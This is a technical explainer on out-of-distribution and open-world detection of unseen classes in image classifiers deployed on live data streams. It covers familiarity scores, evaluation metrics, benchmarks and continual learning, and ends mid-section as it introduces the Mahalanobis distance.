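# Detecting and labelling unseen classes on a live data stream

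## Classifiers and the classes they were never trained on

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list before training and collect labelled examples of every class on it. After deployment, the classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of these classes, so any class it assigns them is wrong. One remedy is to detect these inputs and add their classes to the trained model, but researchers have mostly studied these two steps in separate fields. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a system that works through a stream of inputs, requests labels for the unfamiliar ones and adds new classes to its list.

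In Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, ecologists use motion-activated cameras to photograph whatever walks past. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, trained a neural network to name the animal in each photograph. A later batch included leopards and African wild dogs, neither of which was among the species it could name. The leopards had recolonised the area on their own, and conservationists had reintroduced the wild dogs.

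For each photograph, the system computes a familiarity score, which is higher the more the photograph resembles the classes on the list. If the score reaches a threshold the team set beforehand, the system accepts the network's answer. Otherwise, it flags the photograph as possibly belonging to an unlisted class. It flagged 20 of the 24 wild dog photographs and four of the five leopard photographs. Each flagged photograph becomes a label request and goes to a person, who names the animal. In the last step, the update, the model learns from the new labels, so "wild dog" joins the list and the system stops flagging wild dogs.

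Miao and colleagues tested the update on an earlier batch with 15 categories that the first version of the network lacked. Experts labelled the 21.3% of images that the system had flagged. The other images kept the network's own predictions as pseudo-labels, which are treated as true during retraining. The retrained network reached an average accuracy of 77.2% over all 41 categories and 68.1% over the new ones. Ordinary retraining with a human label for every image gave 75.8% and 63.9%, but the update also used a technique for balancing common and rare species, so the two methods differed in more than the number of human labels.

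The system can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance treats an unlisted species as a listed one, as happened with the four wild dogs and one leopard. Under this scheme, those photographs would enter the next round of training with the wrong animal as their pseudo-label. A false alarm is a flag on an input whose class is on the list. False alarms must have been very common in Gorongosa, where the system flagged 21.3% of the 623,333 photographs in the later batch, or roughly 133,000, of which 24 showed wild dogs or leopards. Updating the model is also difficult in practice. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) reports that adding a missing species to an existing model takes as much machine-learning expertise as training one from scratch, and that few organisations had managed to put such tools to use.

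### What a classifier puts out

A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise it. The Gorongosa network produces 2,048 features per photograph. Images of different species can have similar features. When Miao and colleagues searched for the closest matches to a photograph of a banded mongoose, the two nearest images showed slender mongooses.

A final layer turns the features into one number per class, the activation. As RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* explains, a function called softmax then converts the $K$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into output scores:

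$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_K}}$$

These scores are never negative and always sum to one, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the largest score. Because the scores sum to one, with ten classes at least one must score 10% or more, whatever the input is. A classifier with no class for wild dogs therefore labels a photograph of one as some other animal.

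The winning score can also be high when the input belongs to none of the trained classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the winning digit's score averaged 91%. For printed characters from another dataset, the average was 92%. They trace this to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences between activations into large differences between scores. A score of 91% therefore does not mean a 91% chance of being right, though scores still tend to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

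Developers can add a "none of the above" class, but they need examples of it, and RBC Borealis reports that this direct approach works poorly because no collection of examples covers everything that might turn up. The classifier's features also limit what it can detect. A classifier that separates jungle, desert and snow could rely on the average colour of the picture. If its features keep nothing else, no later calculation on them can distinguish a snowfield from a white house.

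### Known, emerging and unseen

Kaymak and colleagues define terms for a list of classes that grows after deployment. Let $C$ be the classes the model learned before deployment, $C^L$ the new classes it has since learned well, and $C^E$ the new classes for which it has some labelled examples but too few to learn them well. The known classes at any moment are $C \cup C^L$, and the classes in $C^E$ are emerging. A class is unseen if it is outside all three sets and the model has had no labelled example of it.

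The point at which an emerging class counts as known is a matter of choice. In their experiments, a new class became known after 30 updates, each from one labelled input. Whether a class is unseen therefore depends on the model and the time. The wild dog class is unseen on Monday, emerging after the first label and known some weeks later.

One way inputs after deployment can differ from the training data is by belonging to a new class, which researchers call semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats, where a dog in a raincoat is a covariate shift and a fox is a semantic shift. (They also call the arrival of new classes "concept shift", a term that elsewhere means a change in the relation between inputs and labels.)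 Covariate shift changes the distribution $P(x)$ of the inputs $x$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the class. Under semantic shift, the new inputs have labels that do not occur in training.

Only semantic shift calls for a new entry on the list, so a detector that feeds such a list should react to foxes and ignore raincoats. Existing detectors do this badly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class photograph collection, matching its style as closely as they could. They then ran nine detection methods on 13 network designs. The newer methods reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to new classes, and on new classes they improved very little on simply using the largest softmax score. In one example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The network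 still classified it as an ostrich, but its familiarity ranking dropped by almost 40% under two of the newer methods.

Several fields work on this task under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts out how they differ. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and looks for deviations from it, including scratches on a product. Novelty detection looks only for new classes, usually in order to learn from them later. Open-set recognition also requires the model to classify inputs from known classes correctly. For classifiers, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the same problem as open-set recognition but is tested differently. Its benchmarks take the unseen classes from separate datasets, while open-set benchmarks split the classes of a single dataset. Outlier detection searches a complete dataset for odd items, without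 a separate training stage. The whole loop of detecting, labelling and learning is called "open-world recognition".

Some sources use these terms differently. RBC Borealis associates OOD detection with corrupted or unusual samples and open-set recognition with new classes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses "open-set" for a test in which the classifier must choose among 1,096 listed classes instead of the few expected at each camera, and does not reject any images.

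### Hard cases

Whether a new breed of dog counts as an unseen class depends on the classifier's list of classes. If the list has one class "dog", a breed that never appeared in training still belongs to a known class, and flagging it is a false alarm. If the list consists of breeds, the same photograph shows an unseen class. Some benchmark builders have mistakenly treated subtypes of known classes as new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found "pastry dough" among the supposedly new classes of one test set, although ImageNet-1K already has "dough", and a species of agaric in another, although ImageNet-1K has "agaric". The first test set penalises a detector for correctly accepting pastry dough as dough.

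They also describe a case that the list settles less clearly. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could be a new class or an odd-looking member of the class "animal". They left such classes out of their dataset. On a live stream, the operator has to decide, and has to treat "cat" as unseen if cats are to be counted separately.

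**A known animal at night.** One of the flagged photographs from Gorongosa shows an antelope almost hidden by darkness. Its class is on the list, so the flag is a false alarm. Miao and colleagues still consider such flags useful, because without them a poor guess would go into the records unchecked. This reflects a second school of thought, which holds that detectors should catch every input the classifier gets wrong, whatever its class. Researchers call this failure detection, as opposed to new-class detection. A system can reasonably do both, but an antelope that the classifier fails to recognise does not need a new entry on the list. The person checking the photograph may not be able to name the animal either. The Gorongosa annotators had categories such as "unknown antelope" and "unknown bird" for images they could not identify.

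**A corrupted image.** Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry dog is still a dog. Their benchmark for OOD detection includes a setting in which blurred, restyled and resampled images of known classes count as known, and all the methods they tested performed much worse in it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system may rightly reject any image that departs from its training conditions. In Gorongosa, an empty photograph from a misfiring camera belongs to a known class, because the list includes "ghost" for such images.

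A class with three labelled examples is an emerging class, and under the rule of Kaymak and colleagues the system should keep flagging it. An input near an emerging class still counts as OOD because the model needs more labels to recognise the class reliably. In the meantime, the system can use the three examples to detect further inputs of the same kind. Some benchmarks will therefore count a flag on an emerging class as a success, though a person might consider it a repeated question.

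Most current systems take their features from a network that someone else pretrained on a very large collection of images. That collection may have included thousands of labelled wild dogs. Wild dogs are still an unseen class for the operator, because the deployed classifier has no such class. The overlap is a bigger problem for experiments. If the pretraining labels trained the network to distinguish wild dogs, a test that presents them as new is easier than the real task. Researchers call this a class information leak.

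To guard against leaks from pretraining, Kaymak and colleagues used DINOv2 as their main network, which learned from images without labels. No labels could leak, but the network may have seen the images themselves. They also tested a network pretrained on ImageNet with 389 of its 1,000 classes removed because they were similar or identical to classes in the three test datasets. With this network, average accuracy fell from 87.9% to 66.7%, and the F-score for detection, which combines the share of unseen inputs caught with the share of flags that were correct, from 78.7 to 66.4.

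That drop does not measure the size of the leak, because the network pretrained without the overlapping classes is also smaller and was trained by a different method. Even when the team trained it on all the classes together, with no stream and no detection, it reached only 71.6%, against 89.6% for DINOv2. A third, older network that also learned without labels scored between the two on both measures. The test does show that the method still works, though less well, without the overlapping classes.

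The reduced network comes from *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022), which selected the 389 classes by hand. The list is not public, but *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) obtained it on request for its own leakage check. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed the same classes and found that pretraining on the remaining 611 raised the accuracy of one learning method from 46.9% to 66.9% and of another from 32.4% to 68.3%. Much of the benefit of pretraining evidently comes from general features and would remain for an entirely new class.

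### Counting the errors

The system accepts an input $x$ when its familiarity score $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, and rejects it otherwise. The false acceptance rate is the share of unseen-class inputs the system accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs it rejects. Raising $\tau$ lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false alarm rate. In Gorongosa, the false acceptance rate was 17% for wild dogs and 20% for leopards. Both figures are rough, since a single leopard photograph changes the leopard rate by 20 points, and the 24 wild dog images may come from about a dozen encounters because the cameras take pictures in pairs.

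Because the two rates depend on the threshold, papers usually report a measure that does not. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random known-class input scores higher than a random unseen-class input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{known}}) > s(x_{\text{unseen}})\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The other common measure, FPR95, sets a threshold at which the system accepts 95% of known-class inputs, then measures the share of unseen-class inputs it wrongly accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detection method that cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one comparison.

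FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. The ODIN paper and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky treat known-class inputs as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang and colleagues treat unseen-class inputs as positive. For Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, FPR95 is therefore the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies, which is not the same quantity as FPR95 with known-class inputs as positive.

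The two senses of FPR95 can give greatly different values. With 100 known-class inputs and 100 unseen-class inputs, 90 of the unseen ones might score below every known one and the other ten above every known one. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs then accepts only those ten unseen inputs, so FPR95 in the first sense is 10%. To catch 95 of the unseen inputs, the threshold must be above five of the top ten, and therefore above every known input, so FPR95 in the second sense is 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. From here on, FPR95 has the first sense.

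### Adding the class

Once a person has named the wild dog, the model has to learn to recognise it without forgetting the warthog. Class-incremental learning is the task of adding classes to one model over time, with no information at test time about which batch an input belongs to. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates this with a network that learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. At test time the network must choose among all ten digits, whereas it would have only two options if it were given the pair that the digit came from.

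Neural networks do poorly at this because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new classes moves the network's weights away from the values that worked for earlier ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what a simple network had learned. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had thought in 1986 that the many small weight changes might largely cancel out. The same network can learn old and new material together when the training mixes them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) ran the class-incremental digit test with four methods designed to reduce forgetting, and all four ended just below 20% accuracy, about what a network would score if it recognised only two of the ten digits. Mixing stored old examples into the training helps but takes more memory and computation.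 Kaymak and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the pretrained network's weights and storing only an average of the features for each new class, so the system can never improve the features it relies on.

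## How a live stream differs from an offline open-set test

Most published results on detecting unseen classes come from offline tests. In these tests, researchers choose the known classes, unseen classes and test images in advance, and the detector's outputs don't affect which images it receives next. On a live stream, the list of known classes grows, and the detector's flags determine which inputs get labelled.

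### The offline test

The simplest version needs one labelled dataset, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It has four steps:

1. Split the classes once, for example into six known and four unseen ones.
2. Train a classifier on the training images of the six known classes.
3. Compute a familiarity score for every test image from all ten classes.
4. Report the AUROC, the FPR95 or both.

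Calculating either measure requires the true class of every test image.

*TriScore* (2026), which introduces a new detection method, still includes tests of this kind. For the largest softmax score, it reports an AUROC of 0.961 on a split of handwritten digits, 0.855 on a split of CIFAR-10 and 0.717 on a split of Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Because the AUROC varies this much between datasets, it is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

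### From open sets to open worlds

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, pointed out that almost all recognition experiments in computer vision were "closed set", meaning that every class in the test had also been in the training data. The support vector machines then in use draw a plane through feature space and give everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training example. A machine trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds will call a raccoon a dog if the raccoon falls on the dogs' side. The team expressed this danger as open space risk:

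$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the space far from the training examples, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both that space and the examples. The risk is the share of the recognised region that lies in $O$. An open-set classifier has to keep this share low while fitting its training data.

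Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

The three numbers are the number of classes in the training data, in the test and to be recognised. The CIFAR-10 split above has an openness of 13%. With six known classes and 94 unseen ones, openness would be 66%. The formula doesn't account for how many inputs each class contributes, so a test can have high openness even if unseen inputs are rare.

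*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extended open-set recognition to cover what happens after an input is rejected. It defined open-world recognition as having three parts: a classifier that can return "unknown", a process for labelling the unknown inputs, and a learner that adds the newly labelled classes without retraining from scratch. If labelling yields $m$ new classes at time $t$, the learner adds them to the set of known classes $\mathcal{K}_t$ to form $\mathcal{K}_{t+1}$.

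"Towards Open World Recognition" tested only part of the process it defined. The experiment divided 1,000 ImageNet categories into 500 that the system could learn and 500 that stayed unseen throughout. The system started with 50 known categories and added 50 at a time up to 200, with tests at each stage that mixed in 100, 200 or 500 unseen categories. A second run went from 200 known categories to 500. With all 1,000 categories in the test, the paper's method, which rejects any input too far from every class average, did almost 74% better than the same kind of classifier without rejection. But no class went from unseen to known during the experiment, because the categories the system learned were never among the unseen ones. The learned categories also came with labelled training images, whether or not the detector would have flagged them.

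Most later work on detection kept the list of classes fixed and improved the test data instead. The OpenOOD benchmark appeared in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues revised it in 2023. They argue that splitting one small dataset leaves too few classes to represent real use. Their CIFAR-10 test keeps all ten classes as known and takes the unseen ones from six other datasets. Two of these show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and the other four show digits, textures or scenes, which are easier to tell apart from the known classes. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes and set aside 1,000 images from 20 other classes for tuning the detectors. Several earlier groups had tuned theirs on the test images.

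*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a much harder test out of labelling mistakes. Some of ImageNet's validation images belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The team found 655 of these images, covering 522 classes, and ran a range of classifiers and detection methods on them. No combination had an FPR95 below 51%, so even the best accepted more than half of the unseen images.

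### The right answer changes over time

Once a system has learned the class "wild dog", flagging a wild dog as unseen is a false alarm, so evaluators working on a stream need to update which classes count as unseen as the model learns.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows how an out-of-date list of unseen classes can distort a result. In a test on documents, the class treated as "unseen" had in fact been in the training data. The detector correctly gave it high familiarity scores, so the AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. After the researchers removed the class from the training data and refitted the detector, the AUROC on that class was 0.911. An evaluator who leaves a newly learned class on the unseen list would make the same mistake.

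Researchers in continual learning test for unseen classes between tasks, where a task is a batch of new classes with its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses the next task's test images as unseen inputs just before the model learns that task, and counts them as known afterwards. A sequence of $N$ tasks gives $N-1$ such tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) treats all later tasks as unseen and averages the AUROC and FPR95 over the sequence. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the unseen share of the test images falls from 90% after the first task to 10% after the ninth.

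In both versions, each class arrives complete with all its labelled examples rather than emerging gradually. On a stream, examples arrive one at a time in an uncontrolled order. That order doesn't affect an offline test of a fixed detector, but it can greatly affect a system that learns. Kaymak and colleagues ran one stream in which all the new classes arrived mixed together and another in which they arrived in five successive groups. Their system, which uses a frozen network, averaged 87.9% accuracy on the first and 87.4% on the second. LwF, an older method that keeps updating the network and stores no past examples, dropped from 59.3% to 25.0%, even though the team had assumed perfect detection for it.

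As the list of known classes grows, the scores also change. In the system of Kaymak and colleagues, the familiarity score is the input's closeness to the nearest known class. A new class can raise this score but never lower it, so an input that used to fall below the threshold may now pass. With a fixed threshold, each addition can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase false acceptances of the remaining unseen classes. With softmax, each new class changes the score of every other class because it adds a term to the denominator, as Bendale and Boult note.

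### The threshold comes before the unseen inputs

An operator can set a threshold in advance using only known-class inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of them gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, as long as the known classes keep the same appearance, but it does not limit the false acceptance rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports false acceptance rates of 60% to 96% for such thresholds on the OpenOOD benchmark, and adds that the rate can vary widely after deployment as different kinds of unseen input appear.

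Unseen inputs collected beforehand may differ from those a detector receives on the live stream. *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) gives the example of a detector attached to an X-ray scanner. It will receive badly taken X-rays far more often than pictures from a telescope, and the mix of faults will depend on the scanner and the people who operate it.

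Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors using images of unseen classes and compared two tests. In the first test, the fit had used other images from the test dataset. In the second, it had used only images from different datasets, as it would before a real deployment. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a linear detector fitted to the network's features had an AUROC of 0.945 in the first test and 0.747 in the second. A score that used no unseen-class examples reached 0.808, so fitting made detection worse in the second test. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets.

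Lee and Kang found one exception, a single constant in the score's formula that could be chosen on a separate validation dataset without loss. This result does not show that a threshold can be chosen the same way, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

A strict false-acceptance target can also leave the threshold dependent on very few scores. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) describes a system that recognises individual cattle by their muzzles and aims for one false acceptance per thousand. At that rate, only one or two scores from unenrolled animals set the threshold, so a single duplicate animal could determine it. Partly for this reason, the detection rate in an early version of the test was 23.8% ± 20.9 percentage points. The revised test uses 50 unseen animals for validation and 75 others for the final result, and repeats the whole procedure over five different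 partitions.

Kaymak and colleagues chose their thresholds so that precision (the share of flags that are correct) roughly equalled recall (the share of unseen inputs caught). Calculating either measure requires inputs already marked as unseen, which an operator starting a new system would not have. Their detection results therefore assume a threshold that may be hard to find in practice.

### Rare classes and wrong flags

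Suppose a detector flags 95% of unseen-class inputs and 5% of known-class inputs. In a balanced test with 5,000 of each, it raises 4,750 correct flags and 250 false alarms, so 95% of its flags are correct. In a stream of 10,000 inputs where 1% are unseen, the same detector flags 95 of the 100 unseen inputs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unseen, $r$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

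$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

For half the flags to be right at $\pi = 1\%$, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 1% with no loss in the share of unseen inputs caught. The AUROC and the FPR95 don't reflect this because they depend only on how the scores are distributed within each of the two groups, so both are the same for the balanced test and the stream.

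Many experiments use a far higher share of inputs from unseen classes than a real stream is likely to contain. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using equal numbers of known and unseen classes, which they call an inflated scenario. Kaymak and colleagues also use equal numbers of known and new classes, with 50 stream inputs from each class. If their precision and recall both equalled their average F-score of 78.7, and half the inputs counted as unseen, then about 21% of known-class inputs were wrongly flagged as unseen. With the same recall and false alarm rate, if only 1% of inputs were unseen, fewer than 4% of flagged inputs would actually be unseen.

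Unseen classes can make up much less than 1% of real data. In Gorongosa, 29 of 623,333 photographs showed wild dogs or leopards, so even a 5% false alarm rate would have meant looking through about 31,000 photographs of other things.

Learning from examples of new classes also takes longer when those classes are rare. If 1% of inputs belong to unseen classes, a system has to process about 10,000 inputs to collect 100 examples. Vishwakarma and colleagues use human feedback to adjust the threshold, and they prove a bound on the time needed to find a safe one. The bound grows as the share of unseen inputs shrinks.

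### Errors and labels shape the next update

A mistake in an offline test counts once, but on a stream it can also change the model that handles the next input, most directly when the system learns from its own decisions. In the main experiments of Doorenbos and colleagues, 100 unlabelled inputs arrive at each step, ten of them from unseen classes. The detector pseudo-labels them as known or unseen, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data, and these pseudo-labels train the next detector. The first detector can be expected to mislabel four or five of the 90 known-class inputs as unseen. If it catches half of the unseen inputs, nearly half of its "unseen" pseudo-labels are wrong. At every step, the system relabels all the inputs it has collected, so it may correct early mistakes.

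A human labeller limits the damage from false alarms. In the system of Kaymak and colleagues, if the labeller assigns an example to one of the original classes, the model stays unchanged and the only harm is an unnecessary request. A false acceptance does more harm, because the operator gets a wrong answer and the system misses a labelled example of the new class. The labeller also sees only the examples that looked least like the known classes, so the average that the system stores for the new class may not represent it well.

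If a person took a minute to label each of the 590 flags in the example above, the work would take almost ten hours and produce 95 useful labels. Kaymak and colleagues report that declaring a class known after 30 labelled examples instead of 50 cut labelling requests by 26% and lowered accuracy by 0.36%. In their experiments, the system read the true labels from the dataset instead of asking a person, so every answer was correct and immediate.

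On a live stream, labels arrive after a delay. If a new animal passes the cameras 20 times a day and the labeller takes two days to reply, about 40 photographs arrive before the system has its first labelled example. If the system flags all of them, the evaluator has to decide whether to count 40 successes or a single request for a label, repeated 40 times.

### Four protocols compared

| Protocol | Known classes | Labels for new classes | Unseen inputs | What researchers measure |
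|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static OOD test (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed list | None | Images from other datasets | AUROC, FPR95 |
| Test between training tasks (Gupta and colleagues; Udayangani and colleagues) | Grow by one batch per task | All at once when a task begins, whether or not the detector flagged the class | Classes from later tasks | AUROC and FPR95 over the tasks, accuracy, forgetting |
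| Unlabelled adaptation at test time (Doorenbos and colleagues) | Fixed set of training data without class labels | None; the detector pseudo-labels inputs as known or unseen | 10% to 25% of inputs in the main tests | AUROC and FPR95 as they develop over time |
| Learning after deployment (Kaymak and colleagues) | Grow as each new class collects enough examples | One per flagged input, immediately | Half of all classes, 50 inputs each | F-score on the stream, final accuracy, number of label requests |

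Labels never arrive late in any of the four. Only the last combines detection, labelling and learning, and it does so on a stream where new classes are common.

### Measures for a stream

Researchers who study classification on data streams have their own names for the two kinds of detection error. Let $n_U$ be the number of inputs from new classes and $n_K$ the number from known ones, each judged by the status of the class when the input arrived. Let $F_n$ be the number of new-class inputs that the system takes for known ones, $F_p$ the number of known-class inputs it declares new, and $F_e$ the number of known-class inputs it assigns to the wrong known class. Then

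$$M_{\text{new}} = 100\,\frac{F_n}{n_U}, \qquad F_{\text{new}} = 100\,\frac{F_p}{n_K}, \qquad \text{ERR} = 100\,\frac{F_n + F_p + F_e}{n_U + n_K}$$

$M_{\text{new}}$, the false acceptance rate, is the percentage of new-class inputs missed. $F_{\text{new}}$, the false alarm rate, is the percentage of known-class inputs wrongly flagged as new. ERR is the overall percentage of errors.

The overall error, ERR, is misleading when new classes are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, if the classifier never confuses two known classes, the detector's $M_{\text{new}}$, $F_{\text{new}}$ and ERR are all 5%. A system that never flags anything would miss every new-class input but have an ERR of only 1%, so it would look better than the detector on that measure.

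The error measure of Bendale and Boult avoids this by averaging over each group separately before adding. In the same notation, it is

$$\epsilon_{OW} = \frac{F_p + F_e}{n_K} + \frac{F_n}{n_U}$$

The detector has an $\epsilon_{OW}$ of 0.10 and the system that never flags has 1.00, where lower is better. However, $\epsilon_{OW}$, like the AUROC, does not depend on how rare the new classes are. The detector would also score 0.10 in the balanced test, so the score does not measure the labeller's workload. An operator also needs the share of flags that are right, or the number of requests.

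A single figure for a whole stream also doesn't show when the errors happened. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore compute the AUROC at every step, plot it against time and divide the area under that curve by the time elapsed. They do the same for FPR95. Suppose two detectors both start at an AUROC of 0.7 and finish at 0.9 after five steps. One that improves steadily averages 0.80, while one that reaches 0.9 after the first step and stays there averages 0.88. The researchers measure both metrics on separate test images that the detector never adapts to.

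### The case for offline tests

Researchers can repeat an offline test on the same images, which helps them measure small differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues trained most of their networks three times. On the harder of their CIFAR-10 tests, a score based on the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.880 for the largest softmax score, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.003. Simulated streams can also be repeated, but a real stream passes only once, and two detectors running on it would soon be learning from different labels.

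An offline test also evaluates the score on its own. The F-score of a complete system depends on the features, the score, the threshold, the learning method and the order of the inputs, so a poor result has several possible causes. Kaymak and colleagues compared two distance-based scores, the Mahalanobis distance and its relative variant, and found average F-scores of 77.8 and 78.7. In the offline tests of Zhang and colleagues, the same two types of score had AUROCs of 0.587 and 0.802 on the harder CIFAR-100 test. A large difference between scores in one setting can therefore be very small in another, but the networks and measures also differ, so the comparison does not show that a stream narrows the gap.

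An offline test gives a false acceptance rate and a false alarm rate for every possible threshold. An operator who can estimate the share of unseen inputs on the stream can put it into the formula above with those two rates to predict how many flags will be right. The prediction holds only if the stream's inputs resemble the test images. Results often fail to carry over even from one offline dataset to another. The nearest-example score that beat softmax on CIFAR-10 lost to it on the harder ImageNet test, with an AUROC of 0.711 against 0.760, and none of the 40 or so methods that Zhang and colleagues compared was best on every test.

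## Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is

A familiarity score summarizes what the network computes for an input as one number. The main scores use different parts of that computation, and some also need data from the known classes. Gupta and colleagues group detection methods by whether they need extra data or computation during training, in a calibration step afterwards, or only when an input arrives. This distinction matters on a stream because the operator may no longer have the old training data when a new class appears.

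### Class probability and energy

The simplest score is the largest softmax output, known as the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c$$

The maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives its top class, needs only the trained classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it works better than its raw values suggest. Their digit classifier gave high scores to noise and printed characters, but it usually gave real digits even higher scores, so the AUROC was 0.90 for the noise and 0.85 for the characters.

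Softmax ignores the overall size of the activations. With two classes, activations of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5 and −5, because only the difference counts. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{a_c/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Physicists call the negative of this quantity free energy, so in these papers low energy means familiar. When one activation dominates, the score is close to that activation, so the two inputs above score about 10 and 5. At $T=1$ the two scores are related by

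$$\log s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_c a_c - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between softmax and energy scores with two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. A photograph from CIFAR-10 had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a picture of a house number scored 0.99 and 7.11. Across six collections of unseen images, using the energy score instead of the softmax score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

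Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score tracks how probable an input is under the training data. But their derivation defines the probability density from the energy, and ordinary training does not force that density to match the data. Adding the same amount to every activation shifts the energy score by that amount but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. They also fine-tuned the network to push the energies of known and unfamiliar images apart, which reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%. This fine-tuning requires a large collection of unfamiliar images, and they used one scraped from the web.

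### Why class probability is not familiarity

A small example shows what can go wrong. Two equally common classes have features with means (0,0) and (4,0), and both follow a normal distribution with identity covariance, meaning a variance of 1 in every direction. The log-odds for the second class at a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ are

$$\log\frac{P(2 \mid x)}{P(1 \mid x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2\right) = 4x_1 - 8$$

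At the second class's mean, (4,0), the log-odds are 8, which gives that class a probability of 99.97%. At (20,0), the log-odds are ½(400 − 256) = 72, and the probability is about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ below 1. But (20,0) is 16 units from the second mean, and a member of that class would almost never fall that far away. The probability is so high only because the point is even less likely under the first class.

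A softmax threshold can also flag a familiar input. The point (2,0) is two units from both means, an ordinary distance, since about one in seven members of each class lies at least that far from its mean. Each class has a probability of 50% at this point, so a softmax threshold of 90% would flag it, while accepting (20,0).

Energy can fail in the same way. A classifier for these two classes can use the activations 0 and $4x_1 - 8$, which give an energy score of about 8 at (4,0) and 72 at (20,0), so the more distant point scores as more familiar. Adding $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ to both activations would correct this, with scores of about 0 and −128, but would not change any class probability. A classifier can therefore separate its classes perfectly and still give no usable measure of distance from them. Real networks need not behave like this example, and Liu and colleagues' results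 show that energy often helps.

### Distance from the class means

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $z$ lie from each class mean $\mu_k$, relative to how much the features normally vary:

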